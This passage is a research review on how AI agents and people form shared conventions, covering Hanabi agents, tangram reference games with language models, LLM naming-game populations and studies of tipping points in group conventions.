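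All these partners were simulated. The proxies predicted about 63% of the moves in two-player games they weren't trained on, and they gave hints about as often as people do, so they resemble the players on one website fairly well. Those players had learned the H-group conventions, which most people don't know. Dizdarević and colleagues wrote that the proxies still need testing in games with people.

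### Language models that write the player

The 2025 tests included DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move from a written description of the game. It averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, or 9.91 when its instructions explained the H-group conventions. Later models did better. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people, although the model teams kept their points after a third wrong play. When different models played together, their score usually fell between the scores that the weaker and stronger models got with their own copies. Self-play agents, by contrast, often score lower together than either does with its own copies.

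Chirra and colleagues asked newer models to write programs that would cooperate well with partners that others had produced independently. Each model had the rules, two hours and the means to run test games. In some runs, it also received a description of basic H-group conventions. The finished program played without further help from the model. The researchers tested the programs with the human proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that a player community built to follow the conventions strictly.

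| Agent | With its own copy | With another run of the same method | With the human proxies | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of self-play and a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

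The off-belief agents scored 19.70 with the proxies here and 21.04 in the 2025 tests, so scores from the two tables are not directly comparable. The results in the last column seriously challenge the idea that careful reasoning from the rules is enough. Off-belief agents cooperate almost perfectly with one another and well with the proxies, but they do very badly with a partner that strictly follows one human system of conventions.

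A written description of the conventions solved that problem. With it, the program by Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, scored almost as well with the bot as the bot did with its own copy. The description did not help this program play with the proxies, perhaps because the proxies copy people who mix and adapt the conventions. Even without the description, the program did much better with the bot than the off-belief agents did. The models may already have known some of the conventions from their training text, since they earned 83% to 89% of the available points in a recall test.

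For the hybrid, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network through self-play and penalised it for departing from the program's choices. This closely resembles human-regularised training, but uses written conventions instead of recorded human games. The hybrid scored best with both the proxies and the bot. An agent can evidently adopt human conventions without copying the rest of human behaviour, provided that someone has written those conventions down.

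The researchers also asked the models to write programs that would score as highly as possible with their own copies. In Overcooked, stronger models got higher scores but lost more points when their programs were paired with one from another run. Stronger models still produced private codes because the goal they were given rewards such codes. In fairness to the older methods, some of the later success may come from knowledge the models share, since they all learned from similar text. Chirra and colleagues note that people who coordinate with strangers also draw on shared knowledge.

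### Tests with real people

A 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory gives a different picture of off-belief learning. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winning agent, Cyclone, which chose moves by weighing 12 factors, such as the chance that a card was playable and whether a hint had singled it out. Kantack first adjusted the weights to fit 376 of his own decisions, which produced a clone that matched his choices 64% of the time. He then searched for weights that scored well when playing with the clone.

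Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with, about four points more than the off-belief agent. Each person played only two games with each agent, so the averages are rough. Even so, Cyclone's model of one player worked better with strangers than the off-belief agent's reasoning from literal meanings.

The final agent, Cyclone, also departed from ordinary human play. People often keep a 5 because discarding it lowers the highest score the team can reach. Cyclone learned to discard a 5 when the team was unlikely to reach that maximum, which raised its expected score.

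A 2017 study by Eger and colleagues shows how people respond to a literal-minded partner. In the study, 228 people played 2,040 games, with one of three rule-based agents chosen at random for each game. Outer gave informative hints without accounting for how the person would interpret them. Intentional chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full did the same and also checked whether the person's hints were meant to prompt an action from it.

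Fukushima and colleagues found that people took similar risks with all three agents. Based on literal information alone, the cards they played should have failed about 38% to 41% of the time. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but people seem to have taken hints as suggestions to play. Cards they played straight after a hint failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the other two. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the researchers found the same pattern when they compared each person's results across agents.

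So these players needed an agent that could predict what they would do with a hint, not just one that was literally accurate. None of the three agents, however, learned by copying people.

### Which teammates people prefer

A high score does not guarantee that people like playing with an agent. In a 2021 study by Siu and others, people preferred a rule-based Hanabi agent to one that had learned by trial and error, although they scored similarly with both. This seemed to favour recognisable human conventions.

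A larger experiment complicated that conclusion. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) tested eight agents, one of which moved at random. Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, then rated each agent's teamwork, including how much they trusted, understood and could predict it.

Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings and beat SmartBot, a rule-based agent that follows common human conventions. This may be because many participants did not know those conventions. The researchers recruited mainly from a university's pool of volunteers and taught the rules with a video before the games. Conventions that help regular players on hanab.live may only confuse beginners, who can at least understand literal hints.

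People's ratings of an agent correlated only weakly with the score they achieved with it (0.35, or 0.20 without the random agent). With the random agent left out, the ratings had no significant correlation with the agent's average score with other AI agents. Two learned agents that did best with other AIs got low ratings from people.

Visibly senseless moves did more damage. An agent that discards a card it knows to be playable throws away a point, and anyone watching can see it. In the researchers' regression, each additional percentage point of such discards went with a drop of 9 points in a rating out of 35. Apart from the random agent, none did this more than about 0.5% of the time, so the expected drop within the observed range was at most 4 or 5 points, which is still large for such a rare move.

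Participants could also press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent had enough information to know that the card would fail. People can also lose trust in the agent when they mistake a brilliant move for a blunder. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that only look senseless as well as those that are, or telling people the reasons for such moves beforehand.

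People also gave higher ratings to agents that used a more varied mix of actions. The correlation was 0.30 when the random agent was excluded, but disappeared when it was included. This complicates the argument that machines should behave repetitively so that people can learn their habits. However, variety here means using many different moves over a game, which doesn't show whether an agent responds differently to the same situation. An agent with one fixed rule can still make many kinds of moves. The researchers also expect that people would want a more repetitive partner in some jobs, such as manufacturing.

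Each of these correlations is weak evidence on its own. Without the random agent, they are based on only seven agents, no matter how many people rated them.

### Teaching norms instead of copying moves

An agent could also learn the principles behind good human coordination and apply them more reliably than people do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, using a road-crossing game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other controls a car that crosses the pedestrian's path. Each starts with 50 points and loses some while speeding up or slowing down. Whoever gets across first earns another 50. If they collide, both lose all their points, and the driver is fined 100 points and the pedestrian 150.

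The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the ones that went well with the ones that went badly. They identified three principles:

- The outcome should become predictable early.
- One player should press ahead while the other gives way.
- The player with the advantage in position or speed should usually go first, with some extra priority for the car because it has less to lose.

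Yang and colleagues measured predictability with entropy, the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over the three possible outcomes: pedestrian first, car first or collision. Entropy is 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely, and 0.57 bits if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. It fell quickly in the best games, but when the players collided, it stayed high until late in the game. This measure is close to legibility in the earlier robot experiments, except that players need to foresee the joint outcome, not just one side's goal. Yang and colleagues call their principles social norms, but the rule about who goes first works more like a convention, because players had no way to blame or punish each other in the game.

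The researchers then put the principles into the instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small, fast network to reproduce its decisions. They did the same for three other sets of instructions. One only described the game, another told the model to first infer the other player's intentions, and the last told it to prioritize avoiding collisions over crossing first. Another 24 people played 72 rounds each, divided equally among the four versions.

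With the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the plain description, 51% higher than with the instruction to infer intentions, and 43% higher than in the earlier games between people. The human players averaged 68 points, more than with any other version. But the combined score was only 12% higher than with the cautious instructions, so caution alone produced a score about 28% higher than that of pairs of people. A large part of the improvement on human play may therefore come from having fewer collisions.

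Yang and colleagues also trained four agents to imitate the recorded human games. None did as well as the agent with the principles, and the agent that copied only the most successful games did worse than those that copied a wider range. It had few examples of how to recover when both players pressed ahead, much as the Hanabi clones had no examples of unfamiliar positions. But the imitators played only against other agents, so the study does not show how well they would play with people.

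In another test between agents, scores fell when the researchers left out the rule about advantage and paired an agent with its own copy. This is because two identical agents that both aim for one to go and the other to wait still need something to decide which one goes.

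## Can a person and a language model settle on a shared convention?

The Hanabi programs that handled human conventions best had received them in writing beforehand. In conversation, people also make up new conventions as they go. Two colleagues who often talk about a noisy printer may start calling it "the screamer", a name nobody else will understand. Psychologists use tangrams to study how such names arise. Tangrams are figures made from the same seven flat pieces, and many look vaguely like a person or an animal, but none has an obvious name.

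### The tangram game

One player, the director, describes a target figure to the other, the matcher, who has to pick it out from a set. The pair go through the same figures several times. In such conversations, according to *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), the director offers a phrase, and the two repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. They try to keep their joint effort low, so a director may offer a rough phrase and let the matcher ask for more.

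Players might first describe a figure as "someone skating, with one leg sticking out behind" and call it "the skater" a few rounds later. They could just as well have settled on "the dancer", so the name is arbitrary in Lewis's sense. Some psychologists call this kind of agreement a conceptual pact and reserve "convention" for whole communities, but Lewis's definition also fits a group of two.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) showed that these names are closely tied to the people who settled on them. Directors moved from long descriptions to short ones with one partner, then played with a second. If the second partner had silently taken part in the first conversation, directors kept using the short names. Otherwise, their references became less efficient, even when the newcomer had heard the whole conversation and seen the figures.

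General practice explains only part of the improvement. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 151 pairs played with ten figures, five of which were the target in every block and five only once. Matchers chose faster as the game went on, and they sped up more on the repeated figures.

### People, GPT-5 and mixed pairs

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had people and OpenAI's GPT-5 play the game in every combination. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, and each of ten humanlike figures came up once per block. In each round, the director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both saw whether the choice was right. The players then swapped roles. The 109 participants, student volunteers from a university pool, did not know whether their partner was a person. GPT-5 received the same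 instructions, plus notes on formatting its answers.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block to last | 81% to 93% | 56% to 99% | 54% to about 70% |
| Words per description, first block to last | 20 to 6 | 58 to 56 | about 30 in the last block |
| Descriptions by analogy ("the ice skater") | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Descriptions by geometry | 12% | 38% | 23% |
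| Descriptions mixing the two | 13% | 57% | 52% |

The copies of GPT-5 began almost as badly as the mixed pairs, but they reached 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth. They used long lists of triangles and angles that hardly got shorter. The mixed pairs improved at about the same pace as the human pairs, but they started so far behind that they never reached the human pairs' starting level.

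Jones and colleagues also measured how much of a pair's wording carried over from one block to the next. For two descriptions of the same figure, they divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both. If "leaping dancer, tiny foot" becomes "leaping dancer", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs, but only to 0.30 in mixed pairs. The copies of GPT-5 had the highest overlap throughout, but dropping words lowers the score, so part of their lead over the human pairs comes from never shortening their descriptions.

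Directors generally stayed closer to their pair's last description of a figure if the matcher had understood it. The only exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person, where past success made no significant difference. This may help explain the mixed pairs' trouble, because a person who had learned what one of GPT-5's descriptions meant could not count on hearing it again.

### Telling the model to sound human

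The first experiment left open whether GPT-5's style was the problem. Perhaps people cannot keep track of 58 words about triangles but would do fine with a model that wrote as they do. To test this, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 people who played with this "humanlike" version, 39 who played with the original version and 32 pairs of people.

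The imitation was good. The model's partners received descriptions about as short as those in human pairs, and most were now analogies. The model also began to stick with descriptions that had worked. Its partners rated it as more helpful and adaptable than the original, and 59% of them took it for a person, compared with 12% for the original and 84% for real people. (Whether a model should be allowed to pass in this way is a matter for a later section.)

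Accuracy improved, but the gain was barely significant, and word overlap did not rise significantly. Mixed pairs still did clearly worse than human pairs on both measures, and the accuracy gap was very large relative to the statistical noise. But two copies of the humanlike version playing together used short descriptions and were very accurate.

Jones and colleagues concluded that imitating a partner's style is different from sharing the partner's way of seeing things. Two people who look at a tangram tend to see similar likenesses in it, so a few words are enough to start a convention. The same is true of two copies of GPT-5, because they have the same training. But a person and GPT-5 may each use a short, natural-sounding phrase that suggests a different figure to the other. On this view, forming a convention depends on the pairing, and two players who can each form one with their own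 kind may still be unable to form one together.

### Other explanations

The sample is unlikely to explain why people had trouble coordinating with the model. Students from the same pool coordinated well with each other, and the researchers assigned partners at random. More than a third of the recruits to the first experiment did not finish, often because somebody disconnected, but older adults recruited online later had similar trouble with a different model.

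People might also have tried less hard because they suspected their partner was a machine. In the first experiment, 83% of GPT-5's partners thought it was a machine, and people wrote longer descriptions for it than for other people. Suspicion explains the second experiment less well, because most of the humanlike version's partners believed they were playing with a person and still did badly.

The prompt is a more serious worry. Jones and colleagues refined it by watching copies of GPT-5 play each other, so nothing in the process favoured wording that people would understand. The added instructions also told GPT-5 how to describe figures but not how to interpret a person's description, which it had to do as the matcher in half the rounds. A prompt refined with human partners, or one that explained how people tend to see such figures, might have closed more of the gap.

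GPT-5 may also simply see tangrams poorly, as other image models do. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, gave six programs that match text to images a person's first description of one of twelve tangrams. The programs picked the right tangram 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. They are much simpler than GPT-5, but GPT-5's copies also scored low in their first block, at 56%. The copies' later 99% does not prove that they saw the figures well. After each round the matcher learned which figure the description referred to, so when nearly the same 56 words came back, it could have looked up the answer in the text. That method would fail with a human director who called a figure "the skater" in one block and "ice dancer" in the next.

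This game makes it hard to tell poor vision from a different way of seeing, but another experiment removed vision from the task. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs learn made-up words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes and then adapt them as they communicated. The model, Llama 3 70B, received each picture as a list of its shape, colour and number, which gave it all the relevant features. The 15 people who played with it succeeded about 66% of the time, compared with 80% for pairs of people and 25% for guessing. The resulting vocabularies resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs. A person and a language model can therefore build a usable set of words when both use the same features to distinguish objects.

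### When pairs of models fail too

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of the game with photographs of baskets. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 16 and arrange them in the same order. The players could chat freely, kept the same roles for all four rounds, and saw the baskets in a new order each time. The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so it would reply quickly.

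Accuracy in human pairs rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. Some matchers asked the model to clarify, found that it didn't help, and gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve, even though these pairs exchanged the most messages and words.

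Unlike the copies of GPT-5 in the tangram game, two copies of GPT-5.2 got worse, falling from 92% to 77%. This is probably partly because GPT-5.2 sometimes lost its place as director and described the baskets in the wrong order. That could not happen in the tangram game, where the screen marked one target at a time. The reasoning setting also seems to matter, though Zeng and colleagues repeated the test between copies with only one or two pairs at each higher setting.

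| GPT-5.2's reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues concluded from the lack of a steady rise that the copies were still not building on what they had already said. But pairs that start above 90% have little room to rise, and the decline seen in the main experiment mostly disappeared. More reasoning may well have stopped the copies from losing track, but it did not make their descriptions concise, and the researchers did not test it with human partners.

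Even when copies of a model succeed, they may not be forming conventions at all. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a tangram game with the reasoning setting on high. The copies found the target in 95% of rounds but never shortened their descriptions much. The researchers then made false pairs by combining one player's words with those of a player from another game who had been discussing the same figure. If partners settle on their own names, the words of real partners should match more often than those of false pairs. In human games, about one turn in five contained an expression that the partners shared, while this rarely happened in the false pairs. For GPT-5, the figure was 98% in both real and false pairs.

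So GPT-5 may agree with its copy mostly because of their common training, which would have left the copies little to settle. The test cannot rule out that they also adapted to each other, because two descriptions of nearly 60 words each will almost always have something in common. The rise from 56% to 99% in Jones and colleagues' game suggests that those copies learned something from each other.

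If two copies of a model coordinate largely because they share training, two different models should have more trouble. Zeng and colleagues found this when they paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Whichever model directed, the pairs with Gemini were down to 50% by the fourth round, and the pairs with Claude never got above 63%. Each pairing again played only one or two games, and the pairs with Claude started so low, at 25% and 33%, that something else may have gone wrong.

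Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact scores are probably out of date. In both the tangram and basket games, pairs of one person and one model did worse than pairs of people.

### Training a model to be understood briefly

People shorten their descriptions because talking takes effort. A language model has no such reason to be brief unless it gets one in training. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to play the director in a game with four pictures, describing one so that a second model, the matcher, could pick it out. In each of thousands of simulated turns, the director produced four descriptions. It was then trained to prefer the shortest one the matcher had understood over any that were longer or had failed.

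Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words, and the matcher understands all but the last. The training favours the 7-word description over the other three because it is the shortest one the matcher understands. Early in a game, the shortest description that works may be fairly long. After a few rounds, a shorter one works, so the model learns to rely on what the two have already established, without being given examples of people shortening their descriptions.

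Over a game with photographs, the model's messages to human matchers became 41% shorter and the matchers' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to versions that did not adapt. The model needed to be trained for both success and brevity. A version trained only for success was more accurate but used much longer messages, which grew by 7% over the game. When the model was trained only for brevity, a simulated matcher guessed almost at random.

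This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier. It used four pictures instead of ten, and the model only gave descriptions and never had to interpret a person's. More importantly, Vaduguru and colleagues found that their model could not at first describe different tangrams distinctly, so they trained its vision on descriptions that people had written. The model therefore learned something about what people see in these figures before it learned to be brief. If Jones and colleagues are right about shared interpretation, that step may have been essential for the tangrams.

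Some of Vaduguru and colleagues' human directors settled on short, consistent names, but others kept giving long, changing descriptions, and these directors' partners were slower to respond. A model trained to copy the average director would pick up some of the second group's habits.

### What a designer can do

Tan, Prystawski and colleagues tested how much a model gains from seeing its specific partners' earlier messages (*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, 2025). They gave four openly available models messages from human tangram games and had them guess which figure each message described. Without any earlier messages, the models did little better than chance (8%). Their accuracy rose to about 80% with earlier messages from the same group, but only to 30% to 50% with messages from other groups. It was low again when the researchers removed only the earlier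 messages about the figure in question. Seeing how people generally describe tangrams therefore helped the models much less than seeing what the same group had already called that figure.

The models in that test had an advantage because they were given the correct answer to every earlier description. Models do not always benefit from hearing more of a conversation. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested seven models on conversations between pairs of people doing several rounds of a matching task, and none of the models improved consistently.

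Adapting to a particular partner may therefore matter more than resembling people in general. The Hanabi results support this, since the best partners there modelled what people would do without copying them. In conversation, a model could keep using a person's own name for something once it has worked, and its training could reward being understood in few words. Designers also need to test models with people, because copies of the humanlike GPT-5 understood each other almost perfectly, but the model did badly with a human partner.

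People will do some of the adapting if the model offers a convention they can pick up. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved picture puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. When the model placed the pieces, its software gave each piece a number, and the model mentioned these numbers in its messages. People could learn the numbers only from those messages, but many began using them without any training, writing "put ID0 on 0,0" where they might have described a pattern.

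Numbering the pieces did not make the pairs more accurate from one puzzle to the next. The model kept adding long descriptions to its numbers, so people had no less to read, and some had to memorise which number meant which piece. The model was also poor at keeping track of corrections. One person told it to turn a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle.

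## What happens to a group's conventions as more of its members are AI agents?

The experiments on conversation mostly paired one person with one agent. In a larger group, each member meets many partners, so the value of a convention depends on how many of them follow it. A simple model shows who gains and who loses when the agents in a mixed population adopt their own convention.

### Who pays when the agents switch

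Suppose the members of a mixed population meet in random pairs. People make up a share *h* of the population, and agents make up the rest. At first everyone follows convention A. Two members who both follow A get 1 each, two who both follow convention B get 1.5 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. An agent that switched to B alone would never find a match, so it would do worse. But if one company runs all the agents, a software update can move them to B together.

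After the update, an agent gets 1.5 whenever it meets another agent, so agents average 1.5(1 − *h*). A person gets 1 only when meeting another person, so people average *h*. Everyone got 1 before, so the agents gain when 1.5(1 − *h*) is more than 1, which means *h* is below 1/3. The average over the whole population is *h*² + 1.5(1 − *h*)², which is more than 1 only when *h* is below 1/5.

| People's share | Each agent gets | Each person gets | Population average |
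|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.10 | 1.23 |

When people make up a quarter of the population, the agents gain slightly while people lose three quarters of what they had. When people are only a tenth, each person gets a tenth of the old amount, but the average across the whole population is higher than before, so a company that tracked only the average would count the change as an improvement.

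People can respond by switching too. At *h* = 0.25, a person who moves to B gets 1.125 instead of 0.25, and if everyone moves, all get 1.5. The agents are better off from the first day, while people end up better off only after a period of losses. Compared with the old arrangement, people lose 0.75 per meeting before they switch and gain 0.5 per meeting afterwards. If they all take 100 meetings to switch, they need another 150 to make up the loss.

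At *h* = 0.5 the agents also lose by switching, but a person would still do better to follow them, getting 0.75 instead of 0.5. Agents could lead a population to a better convention from there, but only if their owners accepted an initial loss.

The model assumes that B is better and that people can notice this and learn B. It leaves out anything people value about A beyond a successful match. It also assumes random meetings, but people who deal mostly with other people could keep A and lose little. In some settings matching is harmful, as when too many cars choose the same road. For a designer, the most useful omission is that agents might be able to tell whether they are dealing with a person or another agent. If they used A with people and B among themselves, nobody would lose out. At *h* = 0.25, agents would average 1.375 and people would still get 1.

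### Groups with different numbers of agents

The model starts with two conventions already in place, but real groups have to form their own. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups of 24 people and agents describe the same tangram for 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired members at random, and each member wrote a sentence about the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were in meaning, which set their pay. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an openly available model that accepts images. People knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group.

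| Agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4% |

The groups with three and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. With three agents, the final sentences scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 for likening the figure to something real, and used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18 agents, the score was 0.05, and the common words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The three agents seemed to move towards the people's wording more than the people moved towards theirs, though the difference was not significant with so few agents. In every group with eight or more agents, the people changed their wording more than the agents did.

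Chen and colleagues argue that geometric descriptions are less efficient and harder for newcomers to adopt. Their task could not test this, because nobody had to find the figure from its description. However, people in the group with 18 agents said they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three did, even though they had gone along with it.

The dip at a third is harder to explain. In that group, 16 members were people, so everyone mostly met people, and matching them should have worked best. But at the start the people had no common wording to match. The agents began with similar descriptions because they shared their training, and they changed those descriptions less from round to round. The eight agents may therefore have influenced the group's wording more than the 16 people did.

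Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this steadiness by repeating the eight-agent condition with different instructions. They measured the agents' influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions relative to their influence on the wording. With the original instructions, this ratio was 0.60. When the researchers told the agents to adapt to their partners, it fell to 0.34, and the group's agreement did not change significantly. When they told the agents to stick to their own descriptions, the ratio rose to 1.30 and agreement fell by another 9.6%.

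The result is mixed for both sides of the design question. Agents that followed people's lead left more of the content to people but did not restore agreement. A smaller version of the model did restore it. Its wording was inconsistent, so the people converged more easily among themselves, and similarity rose to 0.725.

All these comparisons rest on very few groups, since the 127 participants were just enough to fill one group for each of the eight conditions. The group with 18 agents had only six people. One catchy phrase in an early round could push a whole group's results up or down, and a statistical test that treats its members as separate data points cannot rule that out. The experiment needs to be repeated with several groups of each kind before designers can treat 12.5% as a safe share of agents or a third as a dangerous one. The shift towards geometry is more credible, because it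 is very large and GPT-5 showed the same preference when Jones and colleagues paired it with people.

### Agents left to themselves

Studying agents without people can show any habits they might bring into a mixed group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five interactions and was told to maximise its points, but was not told that it belonged to a group.

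Every group settled on one shared letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, or around 30 interactions per agent. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

The groups also favoured some letters over others, and not always because the individual agents did. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, statistically no different from a coin toss. By the third turn they picked it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to failure. After failing to match twice, once with each letter, an agent switched to its last partner's choice 85% of the time if that choice was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. Each interaction then gave M a little more support. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias, and a test of one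 agent on its first turn would miss it.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the agents had formed conventions in any interesting sense. They objected that the game's code makes an agent drop its other options after a match, so repeating the successful letter is trivial. They also suspected that the models' training data had described such games. They gave 14 models the instructions and asked what these resembled. Most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

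Flint Ashery and colleagues, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), answered that sticking to a successful letter makes agreement across a group harder, since different pairs start with different letters. They asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent, so the models were not following a remembered script about populations. An agent that knows the game still cannot predict which letter will win, and knowledge of the game does not explain why some Llama 3.1 groups switched from a letter they had all been using to another.

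The reply is convincing about collective bias but less so about how much the agents had to work out between them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) later ran a naming game with 12 small open models, ten of which formed conventions. In five of these, the agents had nothing to negotiate because they matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, the same five models still settled on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50 or fewer. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their results. But a shared preference for certain names can account for much of the agreement even when the lists are shuffled. When Flint Ashery and colleagues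 let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A.

### Larger groups and fixed outcomes

Some of the same researchers then asked whether group size matters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) gave four models pairs of words that often reveal social bias, such as "her" and "his", and recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history. They used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with real models.

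In small groups, luck in the first few interactions often decided which word the group adopted. As groups grew, the luck averaged out, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winning word was hard to predict from the agents' individual preferences. Their first choices between "her" and "his" were almost the same in all four models, but groups of agents from two of the models settled on "her" and groups from the other two settled on "his". With another pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other.

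*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related effect for opinions in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own leanings counted for less. Large groups could therefore get stuck more easily on an opinion that their members would not have chosen alone. Given both studies' results, testing a single agent, or even a small group, may reveal little about what thousands of copies will do.

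Researchers also disagree about whether such patterns count as norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that the usual definitions assume human psychological abilities, such as working out what others believe, and so can miss norms that machines sustain in some other way. It proposes three tests of behaviour instead. First, the members' actions must become more alike. Second, the pattern must depend, or have once depended, on members rewarding or penalising one another. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to end in different patterns, because a norm is partly arbitrary.

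The naming game passes all three tests, though it passes the last only weakly because of the collective bias. In groups above the size at which the outcome becomes fixed, it fails the last test, so the same kind of agreement can be a norm in a small group but not in a large one. The large group's agreement may still be a convention in Lewis's sense, because Flint and colleagues show mathematically that in some cases the losing word would also be stable once a group had adopted it.

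Anagnou and Salge make the more practical point that the experimenters gave the agents a reason to match by awarding them points. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may be told only to "get a good deal", while its training also inclines it to help the seller's agent, and it has no score to use in weighing the two. Naming games show that agents can sustain a convention when matching is rewarded, but they are little help in predicting which conventions agents will form at work.

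### How few members can overturn a convention

A convention can also change after a group has settled on it. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups, where random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a committed minority of members who always used a new name, whatever their partners did.

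In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched, and in some cases all of them did. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other, where it had just one more member.

Limited memory explains why some people switch to the new name even though they meet it only a quarter of the time on average. Centola and colleagues found that people behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 interactions and chose the name that would have worked best in them. By chance, about 0.5% of people will have met the new name in at least seven of their last 12 interactions when the minority is 21%, and about 1.4% when it is 25%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for the rest, so a small difference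 at the start can decide whether the change spreads or dies out.

By the same arithmetic, a better convention, like the one in the opening model, should need fewer committed members. If matching on the new name were worth 1.5 instead of 1, switching would be worthwhile for anyone who encountered that name in at least five of 12 meetings. With a committed minority of 25%, about 16% of people would already have done so. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, it rises with the length of people's memories, and rises a little further if people are attached to the old convention.

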